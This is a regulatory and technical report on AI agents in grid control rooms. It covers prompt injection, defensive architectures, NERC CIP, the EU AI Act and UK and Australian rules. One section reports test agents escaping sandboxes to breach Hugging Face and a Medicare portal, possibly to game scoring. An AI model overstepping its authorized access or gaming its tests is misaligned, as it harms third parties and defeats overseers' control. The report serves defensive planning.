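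Anyone who can write text that an agent reads can influence it. For an outage agent, that includes plant owners, neighboring companies, contractors and, if the agent reads email, anyone who knows the address. RC West gets about 700 new requests a day. At that volume, an agent that misread one note in 10,000 as an instruction would do so about every two weeks.

Filters for suspicious wording catch some of these cases, but the one in Rafy's simulation let through half of the unsafe proposals. Telling the model to ignore instructions in its data also helps only sometimes, because that order is just more text for the model to process. The more reliable designs limit what misleading text can do, on the assumption that some will get through.

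One such design separates reading from acting. For an outage request at the Elm substation, a language model without tools reads the notes and fills in a form with the line, the start and end times, and a reason chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary software rejects the form if the line doesn't exist or a date is in the past. A second agent, which can run studies and write proposals, sees only the form, so a stray sentence in the notes never reaches it. The form can still contain a wrong date, and it has no place for unusual conditions, which are a main reason for using a language model. A reviewer should therefore see the original notes beside the form.

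A second design reduces an agent's permissions once it has read outside text. After opening a contractor's email, for example, the agent could still summarize it but could not write to a queue until it started a new task. A company should also avoid giving one agent all three of outside text, confidential data and a way to send messages, because misleading text could then cause it to send out confidential network diagrams. Output from other agents needs the same caution as outside text, since an instruction that one agent picks up may reappear in a summary that another reads.

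### Test agents that reached real systems

Agents can also exceed their authority without an intruder or a misleading note. In 2026, agents being tested at AI laboratories reached real systems outside their authorized scope, including an Australian Medicare portal and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

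Accounts of the cause differ. Lebanon24 reports that the agents were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve, and that OpenAI's researchers attributed the behavior to training that had rewarded it. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. If investigators can disagree after weeks of study, an operator can't be expected to determine an agent's motive during an incident. Yet the October guide depends partly on motive, because it covers agents that act undirected but not those misled by prompt injection. BeyondTrust's expert objects that responders often can't tell these apart at first. Responders can see which account acted and what it did, so a utility's first response should be the same in both cases.

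These incidents don't show that an alarm assistant is likely to attack a substation. The agents at Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skills, and an alarm assistant has no reason to use those skills. Such incidents are rare even in tests. One laboratory disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations, about one in 23,500. That figure can't predict the rate at a utility, where the tasks and tools are different.

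The incidents show that a plan to isolate an agent can fail, even at a company that specializes in AI. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CISA, the NSA and other agencies have urged developers to strengthen their test environments. That guidance is voluntary and addresses the developers of the most advanced models, so a utility has to test its own barriers. Before connecting an agent, and after every network change, staff should log in to a test copy of the system with the agent's account and try to reach the internet, SCADA's command interface, the approval records and the log's delete function. Every attempt should fail and leave a record. If one succeeds, that path counts toward the agent's authority level, even if the agent has never used it.

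## What North American reliability rules require

Most of the guidance described so far is voluntary. But a company that runs part of the high-voltage grid must follow NERC's reliability standards, and it can be fined for breaking them. NERC wrote these standards for people and conventional software. None of the standards discussed below mentions AI agents, so a company has to work out how each one applies to an agent.

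### Who makes and enforces the standards

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act makes NERC responsible for writing and enforcing reliability standards in the United States, under FERC's supervision. Industry experts draft a standard, affected companies vote on it, and NERC's board submits it to FERC. FERC can approve the standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular problem, but it doesn't write standards itself. Canadian provinces apply NERC's standards under their own laws.

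NERC delegates monitoring and enforcement to six regional bodies, and FERC leads some audits itself. The law allows a penalty of more than $1.5 million per violation per day, so an improperly authorized account that stayed open for 90 days could in theory cost a company over $135 million. Actual penalties are far smaller. In 2019, NERC fined an unnamed company $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards. Many minor violations end without a fine once the company fixes the problem.

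Under NERC's registration rules, a company remains solely responsible for tasks it delegates. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes a company that hired a contractor to keep its firewall rules up to date. The contractor didn't do the work, which left unnecessary connections open, and nobody at the company checked. A company that gives such work to an AI agent should expect to remain responsible for it too.

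### Which version applies

Each standard's number ends with its version. In March 2026, FERC approved 11 updated CIP standards that allow secure use of virtualization, in which one physical computer runs several separate virtual ones, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. On the same day, it approved CIP-002-8, which has a new definition of a control center, and CIP-003-11, which adds password rules for remote users and intrusion detection at low-impact systems. CIP-003-11 will replace CIP-003-10, which FERC approved that day as part of the virtualization rule (FERC, 2026).

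| Standard | Subject | Older version | Approved replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Rating systems by impact | CIP-002-5.1a | CIP-002-8 |
| CIP-004 | Access to systems and information | CIP-004-7 | CIP-004-8 |
| CIP-005 | Network perimeter | CIP-005-7 | CIP-005-8 |
| CIP-010 | Configuration changes | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 |
| CIP-013 | Suppliers | CIP-013-2 | CIP-013-3 |

A new version of a standard doesn't take effect as soon as FERC approves it. The FERC audit report published in October 2026 still referred to CIP-002-5.1a and CIP-004-7. The explanations below follow the older versions. A company should check each enforcement date on NERC's website before relying on either column.

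### The 15-minute test

CIP-002 requires a company to identify its Bulk Electric System (BES) Cyber Systems and rate each as high, medium or low impact. These systems are made up of programmable devices, including their software and data. Under the definition FERC quotes, a device is covered if its loss, degradation or misuse would, "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation", harm equipment that the bulk grid needs. For an AI agent, this test applies to the server it runs on.

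The time is counted from when the device does something wrong or fails to do something it should have done, even if an intruder entered the server months earlier. The word "misuse" means that the company has to consider everything an intruder could do through the agent's connections, including actions the company never intended. The company can't leave out a device on the grounds that other equipment could take over from whatever the device affects.

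| Agent | Possible harm within 15 minutes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes alarms | The operator misses an overload | Depends on how operators use the summary |
| Drafts switching orders | None if staff review the draft hours before switching; a wrong breaker opens if they use it at once | Outside for planned work, covered for emergencies |
| Sends set points to power plants | Plants move to the wrong output | Covered |

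These results are interpretations, since neither NERC nor FERC has published a ruling on any of the three agents. The alarm summarizer is the hardest to judge. If it displays a summary beside the full alarm list but omits an overload on a line that can carry the extra current for only ten minutes, an operator who relies on the summary may lose the line within the 15 minutes. The company could answer that the full list was also on the screen, but an auditor might treat the list as a backup, which the definition doesn't allow the company to count. The company has a better case for leaving the summarizer out if its procedures require operators to work from the list, though that case weakens if an alarm flood makes doing so impossible.

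An agent that drafts the next day's switching order does no harm within 15 minutes of writing it, because a second person has to review the draft first. If the company also lets operators use the agent in an emergency, a breaker may open two minutes after the agent names it, so the company has to rate the agent's server for emergency use, even if that use is rare.

The set-point agent is the clearest case, because plants can start adjusting their output as soon as they receive a new target. The agent that updates line ratings also belongs in this group, because dispatch software soon passes its changes on to the plants.

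Once a system is covered, its impact rating determines how many rules apply. The control centers of reliability coordinators, and of many large balancing authorities and transmission operators, are high impact. A control center that operates power plants is at least medium impact if the plants total 1,500 MW or more in one interconnection. Low-impact systems need only the shorter set of controls in CIP-003.

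Companies have misapplied the 1,500 MW threshold, and an agent could repeat their mistakes. FERC's auditors found companies operating more than 500 small generators, totaling over 1,700 MVA (roughly 1,700 MW), and some companies had left such generators out of the calculation. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a related problem that the auditors found a year later. Affiliates and outside firms were controlling plants for several companies from one place, and each company rated itself low impact although the plants together met the medium-impact criteria. If a vendor's agent sent set points from one control center for three companies with 600 MW each, it would control 1,800 MW, and none of the three would see that total in its own records.

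An agent's server can also fall under the rules because of the network it is on. Any device connected within the protected network of a BES Cyber System becomes a "Protected Cyber Asset" and takes the highest impact rating in that network. If a company puts the alarm summarizer on the same protected network as a high-impact EMS, most of the high-impact rules will apply to the summarizer even if it falls outside the 15-minute test. If it does fall outside the test, the company can avoid those rules by running it on the business network with a one-way data feed.

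### Access, perimeter and suppliers

Suppose a transmission operator puts its switching-order agent on a server inside the protected network of a high-impact control center. Under CIP-004, the company has to authorize each person's access to the system according to need, check the person's identity and criminal record, review the access regularly, and remove it when the person leaves. These rules cover individuals, not software, so the company has to apply them to the people who control the agent, including any vendor engineer who can change its instructions. If the agent works through an employee's account, the company must shut that account down when the employee resigns, which may stop the agent in the middle of a shift. This is another reason to give the agent its own identity.

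CIP-004 also protects BES Cyber System Information, which is information that someone could use to gain unauthorized access to a system or threaten its security. A device name alone doesn't qualify, but an agent can combine device names, network addresses and access procedures from several documents into an answer that does. If it gives that answer to an employee who isn't authorized to see it, the company may have broken the rule even though none of the source documents qualified on its own. A company should therefore classify the information an agent can assemble as well as the files it can read.

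Under CIP-005, all traffic into or out of the protected network must pass through controlled access points. The company has to give a reason for each permitted connection and block the rest. An agent that calls a language model in a vendor's cloud needs an outbound connection, and its reliance on the model may be an acceptable reason to permit one. That rule does not cover what the agent does with the model's reply.

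Stricter remote access rules, including encryption and multifactor authentication, apply when a person connects from outside the network. NERC's long-standing definition of "interactive" remote access excludes communication between systems. An outside agent that connects on its own schedule would probably count as a system, so these rules might not apply to it, even though it can explore and choose its next step much as a person can. If a vendor operates the agent, CIP-005 still requires the company to be able to see the vendor's active connections and cut them off, whether a person or a program opened them.

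CIP-013 requires companies to have a plan for security risks from suppliers of high- and medium-impact systems. The plan has to cover, among other things, how vendors will report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, and how the company will verify that software is genuine and unaltered. It doesn't have to cover notice that an update will change how a model behaves. CIP-013 also doesn't oblige companies to renegotiate existing contracts, though they can still ask vendors for these terms. An agent added as a new feature of an old EMS product may therefore come with none of them.

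A newer standard, CIP-015-1, may help detect an agent that goes beyond its task. FERC approved it in June 2025 (MRO, 2026). It requires companies to monitor traffic inside the protected network as well as at its edge. FERC also directed NERC to extend this requirement to access-control systems outside the perimeter. Such monitoring could detect the agent's server trying to contact an RTU, but it couldn't detect that a correctly addressed proposal named the wrong breaker.

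### A model update that leaves the baseline unchanged

CIP-010 requires a company to record a baseline configuration for each covered system. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Before changing any of these, the company must authorize the change and check which security controls it could affect. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change beforehand and look for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days.

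Suppose an alarm summarizer runs on the company's server but uses a model in the vendor's cloud. Overnight, the vendor replaces the model with a newer one under the same product name. The new model writes shorter summaries and omits repeated low-voltage warnings, which were the first sign of trouble at one substation. The server still has version 4.2 of the agent software, one open port and the same patches, so the next 35-day check against its baseline finds nothing wrong.

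Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that such an update may never go through a utility's change process. Running the model on the utility's own server makes the update easier to catch, because replacing the model there would probably count as a software change. CIP-010 still wouldn't require anyone to check whether the summaries had become worse.

*AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, lists changes to AI tools that should lead a company to reconsider an earlier approval. Ampyx Cyber sells compliance services, so it gains when companies do more of this work, but most of the records it proposes would cost little to keep. The table applies the idea to the agents discussed here.

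| Change | Does the baseline change? | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| New agent software on the company's server | Yes | The source, integrity check and test results |
| New hosted model under the same name | No | The model's identifier, date, test results and a way back |
| Edited prompt | Unclear, since it might count as custom software | Both versions and who approved the edit |
| Permission to write as well as read | Not necessarily | Permissions before and after |
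| Timeout default changed from "reject" to "approve" | Not necessarily | Who approved it, and the new authority level |

Ampyx Cyber also recommends asking whether an update expands what a tool can monitor, recommend or execute. If it does, the company may have to repeat the 15-minute test and the impact rating. For example, a new connector that lets the summarizer acknowledge alarms might require changing only one setting, but it would weaken the case for leaving the summarizer out. The section "Testing an agent before connection and after each change" covers how to retest the agent itself.

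### What FERC's auditors found

FERC staff's report on the 2026 audits, released on October 13, included AI tools among its lessons for the first time. The report uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, citing ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples. According to Ampyx Cyber's summary, companies were increasingly using such tools within networks covered by the CIP standards and generally controlled them, but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and protected information. The staff connected this to the parts of CIP-004 on authorizing, reviewing and revoking access.

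These tools are office assistants, so the finding has little bearing on agents built for the control room. It does show that auditors now look for AI tools in covered networks. A company that can't list its AI tools, what each can read, and who approved that access should expect trouble in its next audit. The report also lists points to consider under the standards on perimeters, system security, information protection and suppliers, but it creates no new standard.

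The October 2025 report is more directly relevant to an agent running in a vendor's cloud. FERC staff explained that NERC developed the first CIP standards before cloud services existed, and the versions in force at the time of the report didn't mention them. CIP-004 requires a company to confirm background checks, which it may be unable to do for a cloud provider's employees. CIP-010 requires it to record its systems' configurations, but cloud providers often keep this information hidden. A provider is also unlikely to let a customer actively probe its systems for weaknesses.

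The auditors found two companies using cloud services for functions covered by the standards. One service controlled physical access to protected areas, and the other supplied multifactor authentication for remote access to devices inside the perimeter. Neither company could demonstrate compliance or had a written agreement with its provider on roles, security controls and compliance. Some vendors had claimed CIP compliance for cloud products that met only one of the relevant standards.

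Cloud services are a more realistic option at low-impact sites, where fewer rules apply. But a company that adds generation and moves up to medium impact may no longer be able to demonstrate compliance for a service it already depends on. How to comply is also clearer when companies store protected information in the cloud. NERC has endorsed guidance for this, and the auditors found that companies generally had suitable controls. A planning agent that reads protected diagrams in a vendor's cloud may therefore be acceptable. A cloud agent that meets the 15-minute test at a high- or medium-impact control center would be very hard to defend in an audit. The virtualization rule doesn't settle how the standards should treat cloud services, and NERC has a separate project to adapt them.

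### Operating standards and the person on shift

The CIP standards protect computers. Other NERC standards govern how companies run the grid, and they depend on a responsible person being on duty.

Under PER-003, reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators must staff their real-time positions with operators who hold a NERC certificate. An agent can't hold one, so it can't fill those positions. A company may still run a smaller shift because it has an agent, as long as the remaining operators are certified and cover the required positions. PER-003 doesn't limit how many recommendations one person can supervise.

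COM-002 governs Operating Instructions, which are commands from operating personnel to change or preserve the state of equipment on the bulk grid. Discussing options doesn't count as giving an instruction, so an agent's recommendation is not an Operating Instruction until an operator issues it. When one operator gives another an instruction by voice, the receiver repeats it and the sender confirms the repetition is correct. If the instruction is "Open breaker 204 at Elm" and the receiver repeats "breaker 240", the sender can correct the mistake. But if an agent proposed the wrong breaker and the sender accepted it, the repetition will match the instruction and this check won't catch the error.

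TOP-001 requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to act to keep their areas reliable, either directly or by issuing Operating Instructions. Companies that receive an instruction must follow it unless they physically can't or it would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. They may not refuse it just because they doubt it is wise, so when an operator bases an instruction on an AI agent's proposal, that operator's review may be the last check on the proposal.

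Transmission operators must also ensure that a Real-time Assessment is performed at least every 30 minutes. The assessment uses live data to evaluate the grid's present condition and what would happen after a failure. An agent could start the N-1 study, which tests the loss of any single component, and summarize the results, but the company would still have to meet the deadline if the agent stopped. A report based on measurements that stopped updating three hours ago wouldn't satisfy a requirement for real-time data, even if the report had a current timestamp.

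A related standard, TOP-010, addresses the kind of alarm failure that left FirstEnergy's operators unaware of problems on their grid in 2003. It requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a monitor that warns control room staff when the alarm processor fails. It isn't clear whether an AI summary counts as part of the alarm processor. If staff rely on the summary to find out about alarms, a company would be wise to treat it as part of the processor.

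None of these standards requires a person to approve every action, and AGC has sent signals to power plants automatically for decades. The standards therefore don't clearly forbid an agent at the "act" level, although the company would remain responsible for everything the agent did. Violating a reliability standard doesn't require intent, so the company couldn't excuse a violation by blaming the agent's decision, just as it couldn't by blaming a faulty relay setting.

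### FERC's guidance on AI in energy trading

FERC has addressed reliance on AI more directly in energy trading. It published its first compliance guidance on the subject in its annual enforcement report on November 19, 2026. According to *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), an analysis by Baker Botts, a law firm that advises energy companies, FERC states that relying on AI is no defense against a charge of market manipulation. Market manipulation, unlike a reliability violation, requires proof of intent, and a trader can't avoid that element by letting software choose the trades.

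FERC recommends that traders test AI strategies against past market data, audit them regularly, train staff on the risks and keep their prompts. Existing rules on trading records may require some sellers to keep those prompts for five years. How people train and supervise an AI system would be important evidence of their intent.

The guidance covers trading, not grid operation, so proposing a switching order doesn't make a control-room agent subject to it. But one of its warnings matters to a company that both operates transmission lines and trades power. FERC's Standards of Conduct forbid a transmission company from favoring its trading affiliate. Suppose the control room and the affiliate use the same agent, and a trader asks it why prices might rise tomorrow. If the agent mentions a line outage that the company hasn't made public, the company may have broken a binding rule without anyone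 intending to. Using separate agents with separate data would prevent this.

### What is binding and what is advice

Companies can easily confuse these documents because the same organizations issue mandatory standards and voluntary advice, often on the same topic.

| Document | Status | Use for a company with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| FERC-approved reliability standards | Binding once in force | Set the minimum for covered systems and operations |
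| FERC staff's audit reports | Advice, not binding even on FERC's commissioners | Show what auditors found and may look for |
| FERC's AI trading guidance | Advice about binding market rules | Applies to trading |
| NERC's CIP roadmap | Plan | Points to possible future standards |
| CISA's guidance on AI and zero trust | Advice | Covers questions the standards leave out |

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) evaluates whether the CIP standards provide enough baseline protection against new risks and sets a direction for improving them. Its conclusions become binding only after drafting, a vote and FERC's approval. That process often takes years, so a company connecting an agent now can't wait for the result.

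Even the binding rules leave out much of what makes an agent safe. An agent with a perfectly managed account on a well-protected server can still give bad advice. No CIP standard sets a maximum error rate or requires shadow mode or tests of whether operators notice wrong proposals. Agents that handle next-day outage requests or planning studies may fall outside the 15-minute test, although a wrong entry can affect dispatch the following day. The duty to report incidents, covered in "Reporting an incident that involves an AI agent", also has limits.

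### Distribution systems and the states

The largest gap is in local distribution. The Federal Power Act excludes local distribution facilities from the bulk-power system, so NERC's standards generally don't apply to distribution lines. The standards mainly cover equipment at 100 kV and above. According to Ampyx Cyber, most large solar, wind and battery plants are covered once their total capacity exceeds 75 MVA at a common connection of 100 kV or more. One owner operated above the threshold for over a year before registering with NERC.

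Suppose a city utility lets an agent open and close switches on its 12 kV lines to restore power after a storm. The agent would meet any reasonable version of the 15-minute test, because a switching error could black out a neighborhood within seconds. An error could also energize a line that a crew is repairing. But if the lines serve only local distribution, the utility doesn't have to rate the system under CIP-002, protect it under CIP-005 or record its configuration under CIP-010.

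The rules do cover some distribution equipment that affects the wider grid. An automatic load-shedding scheme that can disconnect 300 MW or more through a common control system is classed as medium impact if it belongs to a program required by reliability standards. Small generators on distribution lines also count toward the 1,500 MW threshold when a control center operates them for a registered generation company. But small solar plants and batteries may each fall outside the rules, even though an agent controlling thousands of them through an unregistered company could affect the grid as much as a large power station.

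State utility commissions supervise most investor-owned distribution companies. They mainly oversee rates, service and local safety, and their powers vary by state. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI, reportedly citing "growing dependency" as a risk, and Arizona has opened an inquiry. Either can lead to binding orders, but neither is a technical standard for connecting an agent. Many city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives answer mainly to their own boards, so the organization that wants to use an agent may be the only one deciding whether to require testing, separate accounts or human approval.

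A distribution utility can adopt the CIP standards voluntarily, but copying their access and network controls would protect it more than copying their thresholds. The 15-minute limit, for example, was chosen to protect the bulk grid and is a poor measure of danger to a line worker. The utility should instead decide which controls apply by rating the worst credible consequence of the agent's task.

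## What Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia require

A city utility in the United States can let an agent switch its 12 kV lines with few federal rules to follow. In the European Union, the same agent might count as a high-risk system under the Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to their purpose. The United Kingdom and Australia have no equivalent law and instead regulate the security of the companies that run the grid.

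### When an AI system is high-risk

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include use as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* quotes the Act's original definition, under which a safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. An explanatory passage in the Act narrows this for infrastructure to systems, such as water pressure monitors, that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function.

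The European Commission published its interpretation in May 2026, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. The Florence School of Regulation expected the final version by the end of 2026. It also notes that an amending law changed the definition of a safety component in July, after the draft came out, so a company should check the current wording before relying on the examples below.

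Under the draft, an AI system in the electricity sector is high-risk only if it meets three conditions, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must be used in managing and operating the electricity supply, and the company using it must be a "critical entity" that a national government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. The safety functions that count include detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, limiting that harm, and supervising another safety system. Tools used only to inform people, reduce costs or provide cybersecurity don't count.

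Under the third condition, two neighboring utilities could use the same agent and only one would have a high-risk system. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) argues that this condition isn't clearly in the Act, so a company that relies on it could lose in court. Modulos sells compliance software and gains if companies are cautious, but the point is sound because a court will apply the Act, not the guidelines. A utility doesn't have to tell its vendor whether it is a critical entity and can instead require high-risk compliance in the purchase contract.

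The vendor's description of the product largely determines its purpose. Under the European Commission's draft, that description includes advertising as well as the manual. A vendor that markets an agent for every control-room task can't avoid the high-risk rules with one sentence in the terms of service. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either. If one agent reads alarms, another runs studies and a third picks the breaker to open, the Commission would assess them as a single system.

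### Three agents under the draft

The alarm summarizer is hard to classify because it fits two conflicting entries in *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission's online list of examples from the draft. The list classifies as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability, but classifies as not high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check.

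In another example, a tool that warns the control center of a coming outage isn't high-risk if it is only one of several precautions and can't act by itself. By that reasoning, an agent that writes a summary beside the full alarm list is probably outside the high-risk rules. But if operators depend on the summary to learn of an overload, the agent looks much more like a system for detecting danger, and the company should treat it as high-risk.

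None of the examples covers a switching adviser. When it drafts an order for next week's maintenance, the workers' safety doesn't depend on the draft, because a second reviewer and the crew's own lockout procedures still protect them. The argument that the adviser has no safety function is weaker if the vendor also sells it for emergencies. Telling an operator which breaker to open before a line overheats comes close to a safety function, and the Commission lists "shutdown procedures" among the critical functions.

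An agent that acts can also fall inside or outside the high-risk category. One that opens breakers to stop a line from overheating directly protects equipment and is the clearest high-risk case. One that sends power plants new targets to cut costs is harder to classify. The draft treats saving money as optimization, and dispatch is part of how the grid functions rather than an added safeguard. But the original definition covers a component whose failure endangers people or property, and the Commission classes a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. Until the guidelines are final, a company would be wise to treat any agent with authority to control grid equipment as high-risk.

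### What remains in dispute

The draft is inconsistent about human approval. Its general part states that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so it doesn't affect the system's class. Yet several of the electricity examples fall outside the high-risk class partly because an operator checks the output. The two can be reconciled if the examples are about tools that the grid could safely operate without. A vendor shouldn't assume that adding an approval step takes an agent out of the high-risk class.

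The word "directly" also excludes many systems. One of the European Commission's examples forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for instance every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead dispatch and affect grid stability, but it doesn't class the system as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. By that reasoning, an agent that updates line ratings might not be high-risk either, even though a wrong rating can cause a line to overheat.

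The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task within a high-risk use. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects equipment does more than prepare someone else's work. Modulos points out that vendors have an odd incentive to decide their system was never on the high-risk list, since that leaves no public record, whereas claiming the exemption requires them to register the system. A grid company should therefore ask for the vendor's reasoning in writing in both cases.

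Electricity companies want a narrow definition. Eurelectric asked the Commission in 2025 to exclude supportive algorithms, and its *Wired for tomorrow Policy recommendations* (2026) still asked for guidance specific to energy. Some researchers, the Florence School of Regulation reports, think the definition is too narrow and could leave out systems that manage customers' demand. The example of the line-rating agent supports this concern.

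### What vendors and grid companies must do

The Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between the provider, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. For a control-room agent, these are usually the vendor and the grid company.

| Subject | Provider | Grid company as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Find, test for and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Follow the instructions for use, and supply suitable input data where it controls the data |
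| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it (Article 26) |
| Problems | Monitor the system after sale and correct faults | Suspend use if the system poses a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities |
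| Before use | Write technical documentation, assess conformity and register the system | Tell affected workers and their representatives |

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard that output, and halt the system safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so even an agent at the "act" level could comply. It also doesn't limit how many proposals one operator may review. But a company that sends an operator 30 proposals an hour, when the operator has time to check only six, would struggle to show that the operator can oversee the agent as Article 26 requires.

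Six months is a short time to keep logs, because the expert panel on the Iberian blackout needed more than five months to publish its factual report and then kept working. A grid company should keep an agent's logs for several years, as it would keep other evidence about a major outage.

A grid company can also become a provider if it builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name, even if nobody outside the company uses it. According to the European Commission's draft, a company also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an existing system so that the system becomes high-risk. A utility that buys a general office assistant and connects it to emergency switching could therefore take on all the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation.

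Eurelectric asked whether such a company would also have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. It would not for a grid system, because Article 27 exempts high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from that assessment.

Breaking the EU AI Act's high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act doesn't settle who pays for damage. The EU's revised product liability law covers software, but according to the Florence School of Regulation, damage to the network itself from a faulty AI system may fall under national laws, which differ. ENTSO-E (2025) asked for clear liability rules for AI tools in control rooms. Until such rules exist, the contract with the vendor has to cover liability for damage.

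### The new start date

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the rest of the Act still began to apply on 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its rules for developers of general-purpose models already apply, but neither sets safety requirements for a control-room agent. Until December 2027, a European grid company's main binding duties for such an agent come from cybersecurity law, chiefly the NIS2 directive and the electricity network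 code, and from the ordinary rules for operating the grid.

McCann FitzGerald explains that the high-risk rules will apply to an agent already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. For agents used by public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change. If it does, most agents will lose the exemption quickly, since vendors replace models often. If it doesn't, an agent could remain exempt for years even if it no longer behaves anything like the one the company first connected. A company that plans to keep its agent up to date should prepare to comply from the start.

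### The network code on cybersecurity

The EU's network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows has been law since June 2024. It applies to grid companies and others whose failure could disturb the flow of power between countries, whether or not they use AI. The code classifies companies by an index of how much harm a cyberattack on their processes could do. Companies above one threshold are "high-impact" and must adopt minimum security controls, while those above a higher threshold are "critical-impact" and must also adopt advanced controls.

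The code would cover an agent through the systems the agent connects to. If an agent's server is part of a process that could disturb cross-border flows, the company has to include the server in its risk assessment and protect it accordingly. The code also sets security requirements for purchases, which could apply to the agent's vendor, but it doesn't cover the quality of the agent's advice.

The code's duties take effect in stages. ENTSO-E and its counterpart for distribution companies first write the methods for assessing risk and apply them across the EU. National authorities then identify the companies above each threshold, which get more time to put the controls in place. This is likely to run into 2028. In the meantime, authorities draw up provisional lists, and companies on them may follow the code voluntarily. A company connecting an agent now should ask its national authority whether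 it is on the list, and put the agent's server somewhere the advanced controls would still allow.

### Great Britain

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published non-binding guidance on AI in May 2025. Its earlier *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* describes a draft about using AI safely, securely, fairly and sustainably. The final guidance asks companies to make senior managers accountable for AI, match safeguards to the risk, and make sure staff have the skills to oversee it. It creates no new class of high-risk system. A company that ignored it could still find it harder to defend its conduct if an agent contributed to a breach of its license or of safety law.

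The UK's binding cybersecurity rules are the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. They cover, among others, network companies that could disrupt supply to more than 250,000 consumers. These companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage security risks, and can face fines of up to £17 million. The regulations don't mention AI agents, so a company has to judge what measures are proportionate for an agent that can write to a switching queue.

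The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to extend these regulations. It would add large data centers, companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Those suppliers could include the vendor of a widely used agent. The bill would also cover companies that control at least 300 MW of demand through smart appliances such as car chargers; North American standards do not cover these companies. The 2018 regulations set the duties until Parliament passes the bill and ministers bring its changes into force, partly through further regulations.

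### Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 sets binding rules for electricity networks that serve at least 100,000 customers and for power stations that matter to the security of the grid. The company responsible for each asset must run a risk management program for cyber, personnel, supply-chain and physical hazards, and its board must approve an annual report on the program.

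The rules for these programs don't mention AI agents, but they list risks that a company must address as far as reasonably practicable. Two apply directly to an agent in a vendor's cloud: remote access to the systems that control or monitor the asset, and storing or processing sensitive operational information, such as network diagrams, outside Australia. If a Melbourne utility's agent sent each alarm, with a diagram of the substation, to a language model in the United States, the utility would have to address the second risk even if the agent only wrote summaries.

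CISA's guidance on AI in industrial control, which the Australian and British cybersecurity agencies helped write, is only advice in both countries.

### Rating the use or the equipment

The AI Act rates AI systems by their purpose, while NERC's CIP standards rate computers by the harm they could do to the bulk grid within 15 minutes. The EU's network code is closer to NERC's approach because it also bases its ratings on effects on the grid.

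| Rules | What decides whether they apply | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The AI system's intended purpose | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU network code | The effect of a cyberattack on cross-border flows | Yes, in stages |
| UK regulations of 2018 | The company's role and size | Yes |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | The use of AI in the energy sector | No |
| Australia's 2018 Act | The asset's role and size | Yes |
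| NERC's CIP standards | The equipment's effect on the bulk grid | Yes |

Suppose the purpose of the agent on the 12 kV lines includes cutting power to a fallen line before someone touches it. In the EU, this is a safety function, so the agent would be high-risk from December 2027 if the utility is a critical entity. But in the United States, the CIP standards generally wouldn't apply to it.

Conversely, an AI tool that watches a large control center's network for intruders isn't high-risk under the Commission's draft, because it serves only cybersecurity. But the CIP standards do cover systems that monitor access to a high-impact control center's protected network, whether or not they use AI.

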